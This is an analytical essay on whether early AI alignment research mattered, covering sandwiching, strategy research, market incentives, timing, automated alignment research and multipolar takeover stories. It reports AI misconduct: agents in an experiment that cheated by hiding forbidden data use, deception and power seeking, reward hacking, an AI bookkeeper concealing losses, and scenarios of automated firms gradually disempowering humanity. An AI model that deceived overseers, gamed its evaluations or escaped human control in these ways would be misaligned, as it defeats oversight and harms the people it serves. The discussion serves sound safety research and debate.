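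Cotra hoped that researchers would learn the practical craft of supervising models and encounter problems such as deception while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. They could also test theorists' ideas. She guessed that discovering or checking long-term solutions would provide a third to three quarters of the value. Much of the rest would come from having more helpful and trustworthy AI assistants by the time dangerous systems arrived.

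Cotra admitted that her projects did not directly address the treacherous turn, but she replied that smaller deceptions would probably come first and that few other kinds of research addressed it directly either. Another worry was that the work closely resembled improving AI products. She answered that a company would choose easy tasks and hire the best experts it could find, while sandwiching deliberately makes the task harder. Exciting results might still attract investment in more powerful AI. She estimated that the industry was spending about a hundred times as much as people were spending on this kind of alignment work, so a dollar of alignment work would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it sped up alignment. She doubted that it would, but the possibility made her somewhat less enthusiastic.

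Two further weaknesses limit what researchers could learn from the experiments. First, GPT-3's medical knowledge might have been so mixed up with nonsense that no supervision, however clever, could separate them, in which case researchers would need an outside source of truth. Second, sandwiching works only while some people are better than the model. Cotra saw no particular reason why a technique that had worked for several tasks and several levels of human skill should stop working just beyond the best humans. That is reasonable for a small step, but less convincing for a system that can notice when nobody can check its work, which is the case that matters most.

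### The case for strategy research

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), Holden Karnofsky described progress on making advanced AI go well as "bottlenecked by high-quality research". Funders were willing to spend money but did not know which actions would help. He listed about a dozen questions and estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people who worked on such questions full-time.

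One of his questions was how difficult alignment would be. If it will be very hard, funders should spend heavily on spreading that message and on getting companies and countries to cooperate. If it will be fairly easy, they could help careful developers move faster, so that responsible people control the first very powerful systems. These policies can undo each other, because helping one developer win encourages everyone to race, while a campaign for caution may slow down only the developers who were already careful.

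Karnofsky suggested that researchers start by imagining that today's techniques could suddenly produce world-changing AI within a few months. They would write down exactly what a developer should do: which task to train the system on, which tests to run first, and what to forbid it from doing. They would then estimate the chance of catastrophe under this plan, and revise the plan after showing it to critics. Even a partial answer would help, such as a good argument that human feedback combined with the five best current research programmes would still leave a high risk.

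An example with invented numbers shows how much it might be worth to know whether alignment is hard or easy. Suppose that both are equally likely, and that a funder can afford only one of the two policies. The right policy lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and the wrong one raises it by 1 point. A funder who guesses lowers the risk by 0.5 points on average. A funder who knows the answer lowers it by 2 points, and one who relies on research that is right 70% of the time lowers it by 1.1 points on average. The research therefore more than doubles the value of the same money, but it adds nothing if the funder would have chosen the same policy anyway.

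Karnofsky also asked how funders who care about the long-run future should invest. These funders had tens of billions of dollars in total, so advice that raised their returns by one percentage point a year for ten years could easily be worth more than $1 billion.

Karnofsky's argument also somewhat weakens the case for more technical work. He thought very little alignment research was both relevant to the hardest parts of the problem and straightforward for newcomers to join. A year earlier, Cotra had proposed work that she said many newcomers could do, and Karnofsky had commented on a draft of her proposal. If he was right that such work was rare, money alone could not have bought much more of it in 2021.

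### Would developers use a solution?

The claim most open to doubt is that developers will adopt a solution once somebody finds it. They see the drawbacks of alignment immediately, while the harm it prevents may be years away and unlike anything that has happened before. OpenAI staff began applying Christiano's summarisation work to the company's products, but human feedback made those products more useful, so this is weak evidence that a company would accept a method that made its products worse.

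Christiano answered that adoption depends partly on the research itself. If researchers can offer only a warning, each developer will reply that somebody less careful will go ahead anyway. But if they have an easy fix to offer, he told Filan, "it's obvious what the ask is". In the worked example of leverage, further work that made the solution easier to adopt, raising its chance of adoption from 0.1 to 0.5, would turn a small loss into a gain.

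He did not think developers would necessarily adopt a fix just because it was easy. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, people often asked him why future developers wouldn't just take some obvious precaution. He thought the pandemic had settled that argument, because governments had failed to do many things that would have sounded obvious in advance. The response was at about the 25th percentile of what he had expected, and it raised his estimate of the chance that people would see the danger from AI coming and still fail to prevent it.

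## The case that the work would be done anyway, or better later

Someone can believe that alignment is a real and solvable technical problem and still doubt that research done in 2021 changed much. Companies might have solved the problem themselves, because customers do not want products that misbehave. Or later researchers might solve it better, once they can examine the dangerous systems. Both possibilities raise *r*, the chance in the model of leverage that a result would have come in time anyway. With the other example values unchanged, a programme gains nothing once *r* reaches 0.87.

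### Companies need AI that does what customers want

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, took the risk of human extinction very seriously but expected industry to solve much of what people called alignment. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he gave the example of robustness to a changing environment. A car that has learned to drive on dry roads should notice when it starts to rain, and either pull over or learn to drive in the wet. Critch saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would forget about this, so he thought one more idea about robustness would do little for humanity's survival.

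Critch thought the same about getting a single AI system to do what a single customer wants. Academics had neglected that problem while AI made little money, but companies would pay for solutions now that AI was profitable. He expected transparency, meaning engineers' ability to understand their own systems, to take longer. Companies were not yet advertising for transparency engineers, and he guessed that they would be in high demand in about ten years. He expected industry to go on neglecting problems that involve many AI systems with different owners, because those problems are hard, unprofitable and nobody's job to solve.

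Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute had a different reason to expect ordinary development to deal with much of the problem. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he questioned older arguments in which developers first create a hugely intelligent system and then try to give it the right goal. In practice, he argued, developers work on a system's abilities and its goals together. Suppose a company wants to sell a house-cleaning robot but cannot specify what a good cleaner should avoid breaking. It will probably get a bad cleaner instead of a brilliant one with a terrible goal, and it will have to improve its methods before it can sell the robot. Garfinkel still thought that the world should spend more on AI safety.

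In August 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing more about it (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would find and correct the causes. As an example, he cited the large amount of research that followed once people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly. He also doubted that competition would make developers reckless, because a company or country that won the race with a lethal system would die along with everyone else.

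Shah called his estimate extremely rough, and it depended heavily on AI progress being gradual. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. He also assumed that the world would keep all the safety research done up to 2019 and lose only the field's future work. He left out other disasters, such as people slowly handing the economy to AI systems until they no longer had much say in it.

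Even if the chance of extinction is 10%, as Shah estimates, research on what industry leaves undone could keep more than half of the leverage in the worked example. That example assumed a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance (*r*) that somebody else would find the result in time. Changing only the 30% to 10% reduces the gain from 0.00055 to 0.00005. But Shah's 10% is the risk that remains after ordinary AI researchers have made their corrections, so keeping *r* at 50% counts some of those corrections twice. If the programme finds something that nobody else would have found, *r* is zero and the gain is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 − 0.0002 = 0.0003.

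### Failures that buyers do not notice

The market corrects a failure most reliably when the buyer can see it. If an AI bookkeeper adds up the invoices wrongly, the client complains and the vendor fixes the problem. If the bookkeeper hides a loss, the accounts look better and the client may recommend the product to friends. A competing vendor whose bookkeeper reports the loss could lose business.

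Shah knew that others expected developers to just patch the symptom and release the system again. One of his interviewers from AI Impacts added that developers might not recognise the failure. Shah thought people would investigate properly, though he was not sure why others' intuitions differed from his. He would also be very surprised if an AI system caused extinction through deception without anyone first catching a smaller one, though he admitted he had no particular argument that this could not happen.

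Catching the smaller deception might not be enough. In Christiano's warehouse example, the company sees good delivery records whether its AI system has learned to be honest or only to avoid getting caught. Shah's argument depends on researchers finding the cause of the deception, but in the example they have no commercial reason to keep looking once the records are correct.

Computer security offers a comparison. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson, an economist sceptical of early work on AI risk, said that security experts' warnings are roughly right and suitably cautious, but that most firms ignore them because they have more immediate business concerns. These firms bear at least part of the cost of a break-in. They would have even less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

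By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad, human-level abilities). He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he still expected people to see the problems coming. He said researchers could already work on overseeing superhuman systems and understanding what happens inside them, but he saw some risk that their methods would fail when AI became powerful enough to take over.

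Shah's career shows why the redundancy argument is hard to test. Companies did pay for alignment research, as he and Critch had expected, but they hired people from the small field that was supposed to be redundant. The companies' later spending is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if that field had never existed. Even for RLHF, their most successful method, people disagree about how soon someone else would have developed it.

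### Was 2021 too early?

Hanson objected mainly to the timing, because people who wait know more about the problem and can invest their money in the meantime. He accepted that engineers sometimes prevent accidents that have never happened. Nuclear plant designers, for instance, ask what would happen if a certain pipe burst or strut broke. But they need a fairly detailed design to do this, and nobody had one for human-level AI. Hanson compared early safety researchers to people in the year 1000 who had been told to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, people should build up a field only shortly before they need it.

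Hanson made an exception for technology that arrives suddenly. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away and could come in a single leap, with the same chance every year. The chance that it comes next year is then 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it takes thousands of small steps instead, it is very unlikely to arrive much earlier than expected, and people will see it coming. Hanson thought that most innovation consisted of small steps. In every academic field, for example, the most cited papers account for only a small part of all citations.

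Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Until it was closer, 100 people thinking about its dangers in the abstract would be enough, he thought, and perhaps even ten. The few hundred people in the field in 2021 were already too many by that standard. He also worried that decades of false alarms would teach the public to ignore a real one. He returned to the subject in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), where he complained that others in the debate had not engaged with him for years.

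Asya Bergal, one of his interviewers, wrote in AI Impacts' *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that she thought his long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worked on AI risk. Those timelines look much less plausible in 2026, now that AI systems do part of the research on AI. His point about needing a concrete design has held up better, and some people who expected powerful AI much sooner agreed with part of it.

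Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that an hour of direct work on a danger is usually worth more the closer the danger is, because people see distant dangers less clearly. But some kinds of work are worth more when done early. Setting a project's direction at the start is easier than changing it later. People who improve their skills benefit in every later year, and people who join a field early can bring in others.

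Christiano held a similar view about direct work. In his 2023 defence of his RLHF research, he expected most effective safety work to come when researchers had systems much closer to posing a risk. They would need such systems to produce and study interesting examples of deception instead of imagining them.

An invented example shows why this does not mean that donors in 2021 should have waited. Suppose a year of direct research in 2031 is worth four times as much as a year in 2021. A donor who can pay for one researcher-year in 2021 gets one unit of value by funding direct research immediately, or 6.5 units by investing the money at 5% a year and funding research in 2031. If the donor instead pays to train one researcher, and recruitment by those already trained makes the group grow by 15% a year, there will be four researchers by 2031, and a year of their work will be worth 16 units. If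 dangerous systems arrive in 2028, the invested money will be too late, but the group will already have two or three trained people. These figures exaggerate the advantage of training because they assume that new recruits are as good as the first and that somebody pays them.

Methods and experience also take years to build up. A company that suddenly has $10 billion to spend on safety can buy computers within months, but it cannot hire people with ten years' experience if nobody started ten years ago. Hanson would accept this argument if powerful AI were about as many years away as the field takes to build, which in 2021 would have meant a decade or two rather than a century.

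### Short and long timelines in 2026

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026, compares how much people could achieve if AI fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is.

With more time, the people trying to make AI safe can gather more money, researchers and knowledge. Forethought estimated that the effective altruism community had grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community's resources would grow to between two and six times their size. But governments and other institutions would also have longer to recognise the danger and spend money on reducing it, so the community's work would be more likely to duplicate theirs.

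Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two contributors to the note separately estimated that, without a takeover, the future would go 29% and 54% better if full automation came by 2035 than by 2027. The main reason was that a faster transition makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize control. Both expected a worse future if automation came by 2045 than by 2035, mainly because China would be more likely to lead. Concentrating on preventing a takeover in the 2027 scenario therefore makes sense only if that work could reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it would in the 2035 scenario.

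Forethought believed experienced researchers who could start at once might well meet this condition. Donors probably could not, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, the note favours timelines of ten years or more. The contributors were very unsure of these rankings and wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead.

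The note is about choices in 2026, but it supports the idea that training people in 2021 had value. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, the most useful people are those who already know the field, and they had to learn it earlier. This gives no reason to think that the papers they wrote in 2021 mattered.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Waiting would be even more attractive if AI systems could do most of the alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems could correct ten known faults in language models. Chen did the work on an Anthropic fellowship, and Kirchner worked for the company.

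| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
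| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source provided does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four AI agents first wrote a survey of existing methods. Five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a way of training a small language model and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received the model's scores on three to five tests. It could see what the other agents had tried, and then proposed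 a new method.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on each test by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

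The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for additional checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, an agent used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on these ten failures.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans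 20%. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 in model fees, not counting processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues did not treat it as a direct comparison. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so part of its score was probably luck. Chen and colleagues first published the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers can already describe and measure.

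Chen and colleagues detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs from the results. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which each run left a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read through them often misunderstood what had happened.

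*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people may accept automated research without noticing its errors. If developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistake, so ten of them agreeing would be weaker evidence than ten people agreeing.

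### What the agents still need from people

These results strengthen the case that some of the research done in 2021 could have waited. Suppose a team spent that year finding a training method that made models slightly less sycophantic. If agents can find a better one in an afternoon in 2026, the team's method mattered only if it prevented lasting harm in the meantime or somebody learned something more general from it.

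But the agents drew on human research. They read a survey of it before proposing anything, and each of their short papers had to cite at least five earlier works. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that began with a human idea to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar results. That suggests the agents did not need a researcher to tell them where to begin. Chen and colleagues point out that it does not show that human ideas are useless, because the agents in both sets of runs had read the same literature. To measure how much the agents depended on that literature, somebody would have to train a model without it.

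The agents also relied on people to define each failure and to build or choose the tests. When the agents trained on only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others. After an earlier study of automated research, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. This only partly supports the case for work done in 2021. Two of the three tests that Chen's team used to check general abilities date from that year, but the tests they name for jailbreaks and deception date from 2024 and 2025. Researchers built these later tests once they had more capable models to examine, as Christiano's view of timing would suggest.

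AI might eventually help remove this bottleneck too. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using automated researchers on experiments with measurable results, including experiments that improve how people check less measurable research. The plan requires useful automated researchers to arrive long enough before dangerous systems do.

That time may be short, because the same automation can speed up work on making AI more powerful. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten research areas by how easily AI could accelerate them. Capabilities work averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety work 5.21, mainly because it is easier to tell when a capability has improved. The author spent about a week on the forecast and chose the weights by judgement. One commenter expected capabilities research to be harder to automate than the ratings suggest, because testing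 an AI system on tasks that take a week is slow.

Alignment theory came last, at 4.04, because it depends on new insights and progress on it is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues likewise contrast their ten failures with problems that are hard to supervise. One of their examples is how to get a model to reveal what it knows, a problem Christiano and others had described in 2021. AI had not made work on that problem obsolete by late 2026, but the fact that it is still open is not evidence that the early work achieved much.

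## The case that competition and institutions decide the outcome

Some people who studied AI risk in 2021 thought that advanced AI could end in disaster even if researchers solved alignment and every AI system did what its owner wanted, because the owners would be competing with one another and any who held back would fall behind. They expected research on individual systems to have little effect on the outcome unless something also reduced the competitive pressure on the companies and states that use them.

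### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts had usually divided the risks of AI into accidents, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misreads its surroundings, and misuse, such as when someone uses AI to fake a video and disrupt an election. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which comes from the conditions people act under, such as competition or distrust.

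They argued that the older categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and therefore on punishing the bad actor or training a more careful engineer. In many situations, the danger would be about the same if any one person had behaved differently. They suggested that after an avalanche, asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

Their historical example is the railways of 1914. European armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis in which most governments were acting defensively into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly help turn a crisis into a nuclear war, even one fought without AI. If it helps one state track another's submarines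 and missile launchers, the second state may fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and so have a reason to strike early.

Pressure can also make AI itself less safe. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that too much braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that better engineering might have helped, but that somebody also had to change the incentives. Regulators and courts can do that within a country, but no authority can do it between countries. States have sometimes reached agreements on dangerous technologies, though, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage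 the ozone layer.

The Uber crash was both an accident and a product of competition, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category reserved for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, and few people would say that of Uber. Because of the overlap, technical research can help even when competition contributes to a risk. A braking system with fewer false alarms would have given the engineers less reason to switch it off, even with the same boss and competitors.

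### When competition leaves little choice

Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along its own path and reshapes society whatever people want. He later explained his position in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Scholars who examine one invention closely usually conclude that people's decisions shaped it, while those who study centuries find long trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe thinks both can be right, because competition limits people's choices in ways that are hard to see when studying a single invention.

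Dafoe agrees with earlier critics of determinism that a technology only opens a door without forcing anyone through it, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". At first, any group can ignore a new technology. If one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. A technology's path is therefore hardest to change when the technology gives its users a large advantage and their rivals are close. A group with some protection can hold out longer, as Japan did when it gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

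Since customers will demand some safety methods anyway, Dafoe recommends looking for work the market would not supply in time, such as ways to catch an AI system that hides its goals. He compares this to inventing the seatbelt before the car.

More ambitious attempts to steer technology face two difficulties. First, someone must find two next steps that would both work, when companies are already searching hard for even one. Second, they must predict which step leads to a better world, taking into account the later inventions that build on it. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, pointed out that alignment is an easier case because almost nobody wants an AI system that ignores instructions. Dafoe agreed that alignment was a very good investment overall.

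He does not think competition decides everything. He moved to DeepMind in 2021 to advise its leaders because he believes that at turning points in history, a lot depends on the ideas and character of the people present when decisions are made.

### Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes

In March 2021 Andrew Critch gave a more detailed version of the structural argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in a group no matter which members carry out its steps.

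His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments and the group still arrives. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

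Critch thought a robust process probably has a control loop, some mechanism that brings it back on course after a disturbance. In the restaurant example, this mechanism is the straggler's wish to rejoin the others. In a market, it is the loss of business when a company works more slowly than its rivals.

An invented example shows how the market's control loop works. Ten companies are the same size. Nine hand their management over to AI and grow by 7% a year, while the tenth keeps its human managers and grows by 2%. After 20 years, the tenth company's share of the industry has fallen from 10% to about 4%. Its managers have kept their jobs, but AI now runs about 96% of the industry, up from 90%, and would run all of it if the tenth company also automated its management.

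Critch did not think all such processes were harmful. He supported a proposal to have regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI, and he wanted AI developers to learn from organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents. In those organisations, habits and checks keep the work safe even as staff change.

### The Production Web

The best-known story in Critch's post begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build assistants for managers. The managers soon find that the software can do nearly all their work, including settling disputes among staff, and companies that do not use it fall behind.

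The most automated companies make deals faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together they cover materials, construction, energy and robotic manufacturing, and in time this "production web" can run without outside inputs. One company adapts the management software to do engineering, including improving itself. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payments.

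People now receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to object. Competition regulators look for harm to consumers, who seem to be doing well. Regulators also have few records to examine, because the companies have stopped using ordinary banks, which were too slow. Even the boards of directors cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only placating them.

By the time everybody agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

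Critch then retold the story with different events along the way.

| Version | Who automates first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers, then engineers | Companies abandon the banks, and regulators lose track of them |
| Engineering first | Engineers, then managers | The same |
| Banks adapt | Managers, then engineers | Banks automate to keep up; countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance |
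| Fast version | Automated trading organisations that use a new digital currency | Governments react slowly because people are getting free goods and houses |

In the fast version, automated factories are spreading across the Earth after little more than a year, but people die out in all four versions. Critch attributes this to competition, which rewards whoever takes the next step towards faster production. If managers are slow to automate, engineers go first. If banks cannot keep up, companies replace them, or the banks replace their own staff. If a regulator closes one company, its customers move to another.

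He concluded that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough, and might be harder than changing the structure around them. He still thought it was valuable to give AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity, as well as to reduce the pressure to produce and help competitors cooperate.

Critch wrote each version to end the same way, so the matching endings do not prove that the process is robust. The argument depends on whether real competition is strong enough to overcome every obstacle. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

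Critch applied the same idea to war. Two countries build systems to detect an attack and promise to retaliate with everything they have. A false alarm then starts a war that kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another human officers follow orders to retaliate. More accurate detectors would reduce the danger, but so would a relationship in which neither country relied on threats of annihilation.

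### Christiano's objection

In an exchange below Critch's post, Paul Christiano argued that the Production Web would require a failure of alignment. If a company's AI systems are aligned with its shareholders, he asked, why would they use its resources in ways that leave the shareholders dead? An aligned company could automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as any other. Competition would force it to produce, but its owners would still decide how to use the proceeds. If drinking water ran short, its AI systems would work as hard to secure water as they had to build factories. Long before then, an aligned AI chief executive would have warned the board about the danger.

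Critch replied by describing how a board might give up control. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the AI to stop too. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but the boards cannot reach an agreement. In Critch's account, each AI follows its instructions throughout.

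Christiano disagreed that such a system was aligned. He considered it a standard example of misalignment when an AI satisfies its board on each decision but drifts away from what the board really wants. He would expect this behaviour if nobody made any progress on alignment.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, and Christiano was happy to discuss it that way, but Critch thought it unsafe to round "nearly aligned" up to "aligned". If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the board cares about, for example, 10,000 decisions in a row preserve only about 37%. But the losses compound like this only if nothing corrects them, and a system that keeps trying to find out what the board wants would correct many of them itself.

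Another participant suggested looking at how much effort the meetings take. If a small team can check the system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that competition prevents even this quick check. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the company needs better alignment methods.

The two men also had a factual disagreement about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He considered an owner who reinvests 95% of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his point.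 The tenth company in the earlier example lost more than that while the industry grew less than fourfold, because the gap in growth was much larger.

Critch agreed that keeping people alive would take few resources in the long run, but expected the advantage of ignoring human values to be larger during the transition to advanced AI. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve those values. In one, a faction that cares only about efficiency makes the economy more productive. The other country feels threatened and allows a similar faction to grow. Each step is too small to make the leaders cooperate to stop the process.

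Christiano asked why this faction would outcompete people who cared about human flourishing and invested just as much for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to copy the faction or invest in its businesses. He added that businesses with the same simple goal might cooperate better than people with many different values.

Christiano was not convinced, because he thought an American company that freely shared its methods with a Chinese rival would lose money and be weeded out by competition. Critch replied that two automated companies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He feared that the parts of each company that were best at making such deals would gradually take it over. Because those parts would have been selected for speed and simplicity, he feared they would be less aligned with human survival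 than the company as a whole. His reply explains how automated rivals might cooperate, but not why they would do so more easily than other companies, when Christiano had argued that they would face the same bargaining problems.

Carl Shulman, who also studied AI risk, expected governments to step in. He thought honest AI advisers would warn American and Chinese leaders if unrestrained competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. A handful of powerful states could then agree on a slowdown or force one on others. Critch still gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out that century. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at no more than about 3%. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers,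 though he thought it unlikely. He believed reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger.

Another participant described how a war could start without leaders knowing what they were risking. In this scenario, military AI systems sincerely try to help their governments but are poor at bargaining, and they recommend automatic threats that set off a conflict. Shulman thought that systems powerful enough to run a war could forecast this. The participant replied that leaders might trust the systems because they performed well at other tasks, especially if competition left no time for proper tests.

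### Where one more researcher should work

Critch expected companies to fund alignment anyway, so he wanted additional researchers to work on how companies and countries with powerful AI could reach agreements. He said he would change his mind if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted. Christiano pointed out that the companies in the Production Web scenario try to do this and fail, which seemed to him a reason to give them more help.

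In the earlier example of two rival firms, neither would pay an extra $6 million a year to align its systems without an agreement. Christiano wanted to reduce the cost to $3 million, which each firm would pay even without an agreement. Critch wanted to make an agreement possible at $6 million. Either approach would work, and the better investment depends on which is easier to achieve, but nobody had measured that.

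Shah reviewed Critch's story in his *Alignment Newsletter* and thought it combined a failure of alignment with a failure of coordination. He thought the story would not be very plausible if either failure were removed. His best guess was that technical researchers would do more good at the margin by working on alignment, but he added that this mattered less than which subject a researcher found more interesting. Critch strongly agreed with this last point.

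Critch wanted people concerned about extinction to do more technical research of a different kind, on how groups of learning systems behave, how to combine the preferences of many people, and how to make AI systems fair and transparent. Many computer scientists already worked on these subjects, but hardly any of them thought about extinction. He was not asking Christiano or other established alignment researchers to change fields.

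One of the few exceptions he found was *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Dafoe had written with researchers at DeepMind. Dafoe later explained to 80,000 Hours why he cared about cooperation by comparing two imaginary worlds. In one, researchers have solved only 90% of alignment, but governments work together and use AI only where it is safe. In the other, alignment is completely solved, but rival great powers use obedient AI systems against each other. He thought the second world could easily go badly. Even simple programs that each follow a sensible rule can do harm together. In the stock market crash of May 2010, automated traders reacted to one another and drove prices down until emergency safeguards stopped the trading.

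One objection is that people could leave this problem to AI as well. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that if each system were aligned with its own user, those systems could design more cooperative successors. Dafoe calls a strong form of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" and gives several reasons to doubt it. AI systems may have stranger and more varied goals than people do, and they may contain hidden triggers that reverse their behaviour. A negotiator could in principle examine the other side's system for these problems, but the other side has good reason to refuse access.

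Christiano doubted Critch's research agenda for a different reason. He thought aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people, so studying and improving existing institutions would usually be more useful than running experiments on groups of learning programs. Shulman similarly thought the more important agreements would have to come earlier, between the people developing AI. If they are right, the structural view is a stronger argument for strategy research than for the technical work Critch recommended.

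### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of argument from companies to society as a whole. They argued that a series of small improvements in AI could cause people to permanently lose control of the future, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system.

The argument starts with two reasons the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. People have some direct control, because they can vote and choose what to buy. These systems also need people to function. Companies need workers, a culture needs people to create and spread it, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their direct control may weaken too.

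A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages and fills its army with citizens has a reason to keep people fairly content even between elections, because a general strike or a mass refusal to serve could bring it down. If automated companies pay the taxes and machines do the fighting, the government can survive without the public's cooperation. Citizens may still be able to vote, but they can do much less if officials ignore the results.

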